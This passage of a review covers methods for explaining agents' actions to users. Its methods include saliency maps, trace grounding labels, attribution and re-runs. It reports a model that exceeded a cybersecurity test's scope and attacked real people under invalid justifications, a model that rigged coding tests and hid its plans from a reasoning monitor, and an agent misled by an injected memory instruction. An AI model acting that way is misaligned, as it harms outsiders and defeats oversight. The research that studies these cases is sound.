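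This is a reasonable result for maps that left out the maze walls and did not identify the objects. In the cherry scene, the maps corrected a natural assumption about what the agent was after. But they were not easy to read. In another task, the same people judged whether a set of maps came from the video they had just seen. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though they improved with practice.

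Alabdulkarim and colleagues reported much higher scores for their explanations, which name the sources of reward that influence each path. A small triangular agent had to reach a green square by going either up or down, and one colour of obstacle was dangerous. The 81 participants did not know which colour. After their first guess, the researchers chose the dangerous colour so that the guess was always wrong. Participants then received one of three explanations or none, and predicted the agent's choice in two more mazes:

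| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Sources of reward ("dangerous blue obstacles") | 86% |
| Average Q-value of each path | 67% |
| Heat map of the expected reward on every square | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference between the first group and the group with no explanation was significant. The percentages correspond to about 20 people per group, so the gap between 86% and 67% is four people. The comparison was also uneven. The explanation named the dangerous colour, which was the one fact participants needed in the later mazes. The Q-values and the heat map described a single maze, and people had to work out the colour themselves. The study therefore supports naming reasons in terms that apply to new situations, but it does not show that influence predictors are the best way to find those reasons.

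Alabdulkarim and colleagues also found that a simple combination of the influence predictors matched the agent's action 72% of the time, and more than 90% of the time in places where the influences were strongest. They then applied the method to a richer game with 15 sources of reward, where an agent has to collect materials and make tools to reach a diamond. For that game they report only that the predictors closely matched the agent's values, and they give no results from people.

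*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared two ways of explaining a whole policy. Participants first memorised the policy of a character called Alice, who moves up in one half of a maze and down in the other, and stays put when something blocks her way. They then predicted the moves of another character, Bob. A *complete* explanation was a decision tree that gave Bob's action in every situation. A *contrastive* explanation gave his action only where it differed from Alice's, and otherwise read "same as Alice". The trees were either small, with four or five end points, or large, with nine or ten.

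| Size of the trees | Correct with complete tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Significantly faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 86% | 80% | neither |
| Complete small, contrastive large | 83% | 72% | complete |
| Complete large, contrastive small | 84% | 92% | neither |
| Both large | 90% | 80% | complete |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. People also found the small complete trees easier than the contrastive trees for the same policies, however large or small the contrastive trees were. The contrastive trees never did significantly better on any measure, even when they were only about half as big. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind takes extra effort. They also think contrastive trees might do better if the complete ones were much larger, since the study limited both kinds to sizes that fit on a screen and were not too hard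 to use.

The result does not contradict the argument that people want contrastive explanations, because "same as Alice" only shortens a description of what Bob does. It doesn't explain why he does one thing rather than another, and there is no reason to give, since the researchers generated his policy at random. Participants had also learned about Alice only minutes earlier, whereas a robot's owner who asks about the short route already has it in mind. An experiment by Madumal, Miller and colleagues comes closer to the owner's situation. Their participants saw a series of contrastive explanations of single actions, then predicted the agent's next action and rated their trust in it.

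Participants in the maze study could look at the tree while they answered, so the task tested whether they could read it. In the war game, participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations to a new map. This task is harder and closer to what an owner needs, and explanations helped least with prediction there.

### Judging which agent is better

An owner may not need to predict an agent's every move to decide whether to rely on it. Huber and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two Pac-Man agents, the same task used in the first tests of HIGHLIGHTS. Without saliency maps, people again made significantly better choices after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after random ones. Adding maps to the random clips improved choices, but not quite significantly (p = 0.062), and adding them to the HIGHLIGHTS clips made almost no difference.

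Seventeen of the participants in this task had taken an AI course or done AI research. Among them, those who saw saliency maps did better than those who did not. They also did better than participants without this background who saw the maps. Each condition had only four or five of these seventeen people, so the differences could easily be due to chance. But they fit the researchers' impression from pilot studies that people who know how such agents learn find the maps easier to interpret. The researchers suggest that raw heat maps may be better suited to debugging than to everyday use.

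Greydanus and colleagues tested a more specific judgment with two of their Breakout agents, one that copied an expert's moves from hint pixels and one that had no useful hints. They showed 31 students videos of both agents, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that relied on the hints | 48% | 26% |
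| The agent that did not | 36% | 58% |
| Can't tell | 16% | 16% |

The students were also asked what each agent mainly used to make its decisions. With the maps, 68% correctly named the hint pixels for the agent that relied on them. Without the maps, 68% had said that this agent used the ball.

This is the best result for saliency maps in any of these experiments, and the question suits them because it is about inputs. To judge the strategy, the viewer must also realise that an agent that copies hints will fail without them. Some students who identified the hints apparently did not realise this, since fewer chose the more robust agent than recognised that the other was using hints.

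The experiment had no group that watched the videos twice without maps. Some students might have changed their answers after a second viewing anyway, or because a new display suggested that their first answer was wrong. The size of the maps' effect is therefore uncertain, but it seems unlikely that so many students would have named the hint pixels without seeing them light up.

### Feeling satisfied

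Most of these studies also asked people what they thought of the explanations, but their opinions are a poor guide to how much they had learned. In the second COViz study, the combination of videos and reward bars produced the most correct answers, but 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last, and one called it "too confusing for me". COViz alone had the lowest accuracy of the three explanations, yet 28 participants ranked it first. Participants always saw the combination last, when they may have been tired, but if anything the practice they had gained by then should have made it easier to use.

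In the first COViz study, the clips without explanations received the highest average satisfaction rating, 5.4 out of 7, but led to the fewest correct answers. The differences in satisfaction and confidence were not significant. Septon and colleagues similarly found that reward bars improved accuracy without making people more satisfied than the videos did.

People can also rate explanations differently even when their prediction accuracy does not differ significantly. In the experiment with the coloured obstacles, people rated the explanations that named sources of reward as significantly more satisfying than the heat maps (3.7 against 2.6 out of 5) and easier to understand than both the heat maps and the Q-values. These explanations scored highest on every rating scale except trust, but the differences in prediction accuracy were not significant.

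Satisfaction and performance sometimes agree. In Huber and colleagues' study, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips did better on questions about the agents' strategies and were more satisfied than people who watched random clips. But researchers cannot know in advance when the two will agree, so a study that collects only ratings cannot show that an explanation improved anyone's understanding. Ratings are still useful because people may stop reading an explanation they dislike, even if it would have helped them. An experiment that pays participants to study an explanation cannot show whether people would otherwise stop reading it.

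### Questions that the experimenter chose

Anderson and colleagues built their own game because viewers of StarCraft tend to notice different decisions, and a controlled comparison required everyone to consider the same ones. The other experiments also fixed the questions in advance. This lets researchers compare groups, but it leaves out people who would have asked about something else or asked nothing. Four of the 14 decisions in the war game were easy to predict without help, and showing explanations only on request would have spared people from reading ones they didn't need.

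Fixing the question also favours whichever explanation contains the answer. Reward bars did well when researchers asked about an agent's priorities, and saliency maps did well when they asked what it was looking at. These results don't show how often people would ask those questions. If Septon and colleagues had asked which objects on the screen a decision depended on, the reward bars might have looked useless.

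The experiment with the coloured obstacles came closest to prompting people to ask their own question, because it began by surprising them. But the agent could only go up or down, so there was only one possible foil and nobody had to propose it. The COViz studies also do not show whether an explanation helps someone who had in mind an action other than the agent's second choice.

The sessions were also short. Students spent two hours on the war game, but the study with the obstacles took about ten minutes, and Huber and colleagues showed five clips of each agent. A person who shares a house with a robot for months will learn a good deal by watching it, and might then need explanations less. They would also get more practice at reading explanations, which might help with saliency maps in particular. These experiments cannot show whether people would need explanations less over time or get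 more out of them.

The participants also do not represent everyone who might use an agent. Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so their results apply to people who can already follow a decision tree. Most of the students who watched the war game had at least ten hours' experience with similar games. Newcomers might have found the same explanations more useful because they had more to learn, or less useful because they could not follow them.

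Finally, participants mostly answered questions about an agent without using it. They did not have to decide when to take over from it or change its instructions after a mistake. The small debugging study of ASQ-IT is a partial exception, because participants could discover that they had asked the wrong question and try another.

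## Language-model agents: records of the run and stated reasons

The game-playing agents in those experiments could not describe what they were doing. A language-model agent writes as it works, often giving a reason for each step, and its software separately logs the tools it called and what they returned. Neither the log nor a stated reason establishes what caused an action, although together they may seem to explain it to the user.

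Suppose a traveller has two flights booked to Oslo, on 6 May and 5 June, and asks an agent to cancel the one on 6 May if the fare is refundable. The booking system puts the month first, so it lists the flights as 05/06 and 06/05. At step 2 the agent reads the dates as if the day came first and notes the June booking as the one to cancel. At step 9 it cancels that flight, and the traveller asks why.

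| What the traveller might get | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A record | The system returned two bookings at step 2, and the agent cancelled the one dated 06/05 at step 9 | Which of the earlier steps mattered |
| A stated reason | The agent wrote that this was the flight on 6 May | Whether that is what led it to cancel this booking |
| Evidence of the cause | With the months written as words, the agent cancels the right flight in 19 of 20 re-runs | Why the agent assumed that the day came first |

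### What a log can show

Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature attribution with checks on execution traces and concluded that attribution cannot reliably diagnose failed runs. Their two main figures come from very different tasks.

For a program that sorts job advertisements into IT jobs and others, the ranking of important words scored 0.86 for stability when the input changed slightly, where 1 means that the order stays the same. The program was a simple weighted sum of word scores, and a small neural network on the same task scored only 0.61. These scores don't measure accuracy, so a method that always picked the same wrong words would score 1.

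The other figure comes from 50 airline customer-service tasks. A separate language model, GPT-5, read the trace of each run without knowing whether the run had succeeded, and checked it for six kinds of fault. It found inconsistent state tracking, where the agent loses track of the facts of the case, in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, so a few runs could change the ratio a lot. The paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. On a second benchmark, of web research tasks, the same fault was slightly less common in failed runs than in successful ones, but only two of the 33 runs succeeded, so that comparison means very little.

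For the airline runs, the researchers trained a small model to predict success from GPT-5's six marks, then used Shapley values to divide the credit for its predictions among the marks. These attributions explain the small model's predictions, not the agent's decisions. They show which faults help to predict failure across many runs, but they cannot show where a particular run went wrong, because the steps of the run were not among the inputs. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same failed run and check whether each identifies the faulty step. Chaduvula and colleagues are right that an account of a failed run has to refer to its steps, but their experiment does not show that attribution over those steps would fail.

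The trace checks are also limited because they find only correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows how misleading counts over finished runs can be. In 85% of 9,199 runs where an attack on an agent had succeeded, the malicious text had reached the agent in a response from an online service. However, 85% of the labelled test tasks delivered the text that way to begin with, so the figure does not show a particular weakness in how agents treat such services.

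### What the agent acted on and what it knew

A log can answer a more modest question reliably: did the agent have grounds for what it did? The method in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* starts by splitting the user's goal into separate requirements. For the traveller, one requirement is to identify the flight on 6 May and another is that the fare is refundable. At each step, the method asks three yes-or-no questions about each requirement:

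- Does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
- Does anything the agent wrote, such as a note or the text it sent to a tool, support it?
- Does anything the environment returned, such as a tool result, support it?

The answers give eight combinations, four of which are mismatches:

| Acted as if settled | Support in its own notes | Support in tool results | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
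| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Mismatch: ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Mismatch: missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Mismatch: missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Mismatch: missed recognition |

Suppose the agent cancels the flight without looking up the fare rules. The cancellation relies on the fare being refundable, but nothing in the agent's notes or the tool results supports this, so the label is "ungrounded". The traveller would learn that the agent never checked. If the agent had instead received the fare rules at step 4 and looked them up again at step 5, the label after step 4 would be "missed external evidence".

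A language model proposes the yes answers, and each one must point to a specific place in the trace. Ordinary code then rejects pointers to things that don't exist or are of the wrong kind, and assigns the labels by a fixed rule. Finally, a language model writes a summary for the user from this report, without going back to the raw trace.

The misread date shows a weakness of the scheme. At step 2, the agent noted that the booking dated 06/05 is the flight on 6 May. That note supports the cancellation, so the scheme would probably label the requirement "self-grounded" rather than a mismatch. The method does not judge whether the agent was right, but a careful reader could see from the label that only the agent's own note supported the choice.

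The researchers ran the method on 548 traces of agents that answered questions with tools such as web search. For 32 of these, a human annotator filled in the report by hand. The method's reports matched 82% of the human entries on average, with an entry counting as wrong if any detail differed. When a language model filled in the same form in one go, it matched 6%. The human evaluation also covered 89 summaries:

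| Favourable ratings | Full method | Same summariser, report filled in in one go | Language model given the raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the trace, at least partly | 100% | 87% | 54% |
| Complete | 94% | 48% | 73% |
| Good overall | 97% | 55% | 31% |

The last column is roughly what a user gets by pasting a log into a chatbot and asking what happened. Most of those summaries seemed complete, but almost half were unfaithful. A language model used as a judge missed much of the problem. Of the 23 direct summaries rated by both the model and humans, the model approved 83% overall and the humans approved 22%.

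These results show that the summaries are accurate, at least for question-answering agents. But nobody tested whether readers could use them to predict an agent's actions or catch its mistakes, and favourable ratings were a poor indicator of understanding in the experiments with game-playing agents.

### Ranking messages, memories and tool results

A trace can also be the input to feature attribution. *Trajectory attribution* takes one action in a run and ranks what came before it by its influence on that action. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) ranks whole steps and then sentences, and tests this on eight constructed runs, some of which depend on a stored memory or a tool. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,351 runs. Its units are ones a user could recognise, such as a user's message, a retrieved memory, a reply from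 the agent, or a tool call and its result.

They tried two simple methods, both based on the probability p(y) that a language model gives to the text of the action y. The *incremental* method reveals the run one unit at a time and credits each unit with the change it brings:

s<sub>i</sub> = log p(y | c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>i</sub>) − log p(y | c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> and so on are the units in order. The *leave-one-out* method instead removes one unit from the full run and measures the average fall in log-probability across the pieces of text in the action. If cancelling the June flight had a probability of 0.9 with the agent's note and 0.3 without it, the total fall before averaging would be log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1.

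Each run in the benchmark has one unit labelled as the primary cause. The table shows how often each method ranked that unit first:

| Action to be explained | Runs | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62% | 37% |
| Doing something unsafe | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| Refusing an unsafe request | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

Neither method is dependable, and they work better on different cases. Leave-one-out may do badly on ordinary tasks because a run often repeats the user's request, for example in the agent's plan, so removing the original changes little. Both methods also get worse the further the cause is from the action. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 85% of runs where that cause came immediately before the action, but in only 37% of the others. The traveller's case is one of the harder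 ones, since the misread date came seven steps before the cancellation.

The percentages measure how often a method agrees with the labels, which is not quite the same as how often it finds causes. A language model helped choose each label, and Chen and colleagues accept that some runs allow other plausible answers. A method that found a real influence other than the labelled one would still count as wrong.

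Attributions are more useful when their units are recognisable. In one benchmark run, an agent disclosed banking records because of an instruction stored in its memory. A user who learns this can find and delete the instruction, but can't do the same with a bright patch on a heat map. When the top-ranked unit is an instruction, the ranking also comes close to giving a reason for what the agent did.

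Like other attributions, though, a ranking doesn't give the agent's aim or its reason for preferring one action to another. In the flight example, the agent's note would probably rank first, and the traveller would learn that the agent cancelled the June flight because it was following that note. Someone would have to ask a second question, about the note, to trace the cancellation to the date format. Here too, scoring the difference between the two possible cancellations would take the traveller's foil into account.

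### Running it again with one thing changed

A more direct test is to return to an earlier point in the run, change one thing and let the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that people should run such a test, or at least use an estimate checked against such tests, before claiming that something in an agent's history caused it to fail.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that reruns an agent from a chosen step in a run. It can replace an action or a tool result, edit the history, switch to a different model from that step onwards, or change nothing and have the same agent choose again. Because the agent's choices are partly random, the software continues from that step many times and reports how often the run ends badly, with a confidence interval.

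With invented numbers, the results for the traveller's agent might look like this:

| Step at which the agent decides again | Wrong flight cancelled, out of 100 re-runs |
|---|---|
| 1. Looking up the bookings | 30 |
| 2. Reading the dates | 30 |
| 3. Checking the fare rules | 100 |
| 9. Cancelling the flight | 100 |

Redoing the decision at step 1 seems to help as much as redoing the one at step 2, but only because the agent then has to reread the dates. Shah therefore assigns the failure to the last step where a new decision still makes a difference, which here is step 2. By step 9 the agent was bound to cancel the wrong flight, so the failure is not assigned to the cancellation, even though it looks like the obvious cause.

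This rule can mislead when a failure requires two mistakes, so the software can also use Shapley values to divide the blame among the steps. In an artificial example where two steps both had to go wrong, those steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step received about 0. These shares add up to nearly the correct total of 0.91. Shah has validated the method only on artificial examples, and its demonstrations use mock tools. Another approach, asking a language model to read the log and name the decisive step, worked badly on a 2025 benchmark, where the best accuracy was about 14%, though newer models may well do better.

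*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a looser test. A language model suggests several small corrections to a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. A successful correction also serves as a repair, but a re-run can succeed by luck. If re-runs succeeded a fifth of the time regardless of the correction, at least one of five attempts would succeed 67% of the time.

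All these tests assume that a restored run would continue like the original if nothing were changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed rule so that the model's randomness could not affect the result. When tools failed 5% of the time, copies restored from the same snapshot all agreed with each other but differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases. At a 20% failure rate, they differed from the original in 20 of 24. The snapshots had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed, and saving it removed all the differences.

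The final outcomes were the same throughout, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the problem. The experiment shows that agreement between copies isn't enough, though it doesn't show how much such errors affect real agents. Anyone who changes a fact and gets a different result also needs to know how often the result differs from the original when they change nothing.

A re-run also has to start from the right state. If the agent has already cancelled the June flight and someone then corrects the date in its notes, the notes will no longer match the booking system. Earlier mistakes can persist in the environment as well as in the agent's memory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix one bug after another. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one came with a clean copy of the code, but 36.5% when they worked on the code left by their earlier fixes.

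The change to the history can be small. Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues kept a wrong claim word for word and changed only its apparent source, in an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own earlier thought. This may be one reason an agent that has written down the wrong booking does not notice the error later.

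### Testing a stated reason

Re-runs can also test the reasons an agent gives. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions against real people unconnected to the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated too, and its justifications were invalid.

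If that belief caused the attacks, telling the model that the target was real should have reduced them. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the attack rate was no lower when researchers told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when they asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful.

The natural interpretation is that "they are only simulated" was a justification for the attacks, not their cause. Alternatively, the model may not have believed what it was told, since test designers can easily lie about the target. The model's separate answers are evidence against this, but they are not conclusive, because answering a direct question differs from being halfway through a task. In either case, someone who took the stated reason at face value would have wrongly predicted what would stop the attacks.

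Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They warn that invalid justifications could make agents harder to monitor, and advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's stated reasoning is that nothing is real. Good behaviour in a re-run can be hard to interpret too. Newer Claude models attacked less in AISI's re-runs, but their outputs also more often included the claim that they were being tested.

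### How far to trust written reasoning

The investigation concerned one kind of severe misbehaviour. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary decisions in *TriEx* by having language-model agents play poker. Before each move, the agents wrote down their reasons in a fixed format. A set of rules and a language-model judge compared these reasons with the move and with facts from the game, such as the chance of winning the hand. Before any shared cards were dealt, most of the reasons were consistent with the move and the facts. Once there were shared cards and a longer history of bets, contradictory or implausible reasons became much more common and stayed at about that level for the rest of the hand.

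This suggests that stated reasons are less dependable in complicated situations, but the check is flawed because it measures whether a reason fits the move and the odds, not whether the reason produced the move. An agent that wrongly thought it had a strong hand, said so and bet accordingly would fail the check, even though it had honestly described its decision. Similarly, the statement "this is the flight on 6 May" is false, but misreading the date may be why the agent cancelled the booking.

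Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a causal test. The agents kept written profiles of their opponents, with scores for traits such as aggressiveness, and read these profiles before each move. Wang and colleagues changed one score, kept everything else the same and had the agents decide again. The action changed in about 26% of cases, and about 89% of those changes were in the expected direction. What an agent has written about its opponents can therefore influence what it does. The models included GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini, which are much weaker than current ones, so the exact rates may not hold today.

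How well the reasoning reflects behaviour also depends on training. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that cheated on coding tasks, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read its written reasoning and flagged plans to cheat. When the researchers penalised the first model for flagged reasoning for long enough, it learned to leave its plans out of the reasoning and still cheated often. Someone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated how much it had improved. The researchers advise developers not to put strong pressure on written reasoning during training. A user who reads an agent's reasoning cannot know whether its developers followed that advice.

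Written reasoning is still useful. It is often the only part of a trace that includes a goal or an alternative the agent considered, which is usually what people want when they ask "why". It can also give investigators ideas to test. In the July incident, the model had written that the target was simulated, so researchers could check that idea. If an agent writes that it is about to take a shortcut and then takes it, that is good evidence that it did so knowingly. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the agent did not knowingly take a shortcut.

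The timing of a stated reason also matters. Reasoning written before an action can influence that action, as the opponent profiles did. If the traveller asks "Why did you cancel that flight?" the next morning, the agent writes a new answer, which it may base on the log and fill in with a plausible motive. That answer should carry less weight than what the agent wrote at step 2.

### What an agent's interface could tell its user

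Chaduvula and colleagues propose that explanations come in a *minimal explanation packet*. It contains the explanation itself, the evidence and context behind it, and some indication of how reliable it is, such as flags for possible faults or a check on whether a re-run gives the same result. They also want discrepancies between what an agent said and what it did to be visible. For the cancelled flight, a packet that keeps the stated reason separate might look like this:

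| Part | What the traveller sees |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | Cancelled the booking dated 06/05, with a link to step 9 of the log |
| What it said | This was the flight on 6 May |
| What supports that | Only the agent's own note from step 2. No tool result confirms whether the day or the month comes first |
| What caused it | Not tested. The traveller can ask for a re-run with the months written as words |

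The third row is the most useful here, but it would have been more useful if shown before step 9. An interface could show it whenever an agent is about to take an action it cannot easily undo and only the agent's own notes support an important requirement. The labels from *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* could supply this row, although they were designed to explain finished runs.

The re-runs in the last row take the most work. Twenty re-runs of a ten-step task can mean 200 more steps, and they need mock versions of the tools so that the agent does not cancel more flights. It makes sense to offer re-runs on request or after a serious failure, and to tell users when nobody has done one. The result should also include how often unchanged re-runs gave the same outcome, following Pakhomov and Nijkamp. Getting the right flight in 19 of 20 re-runs with changed dates means little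 if the agent also gets it right in 18 of 20 with the original dates.

Most users will not want all four rows for every action. For routine tasks, a short summary with links to the supporting steps would be enough, as long as the software keeps the full log, because no explanation can recover a tool result that nobody saved. Only experiments with users can show how much detail helps. Chaduvula and colleagues used their packet to organise their own analysis and did not test it on people who have to decide whether to let an agent continue.
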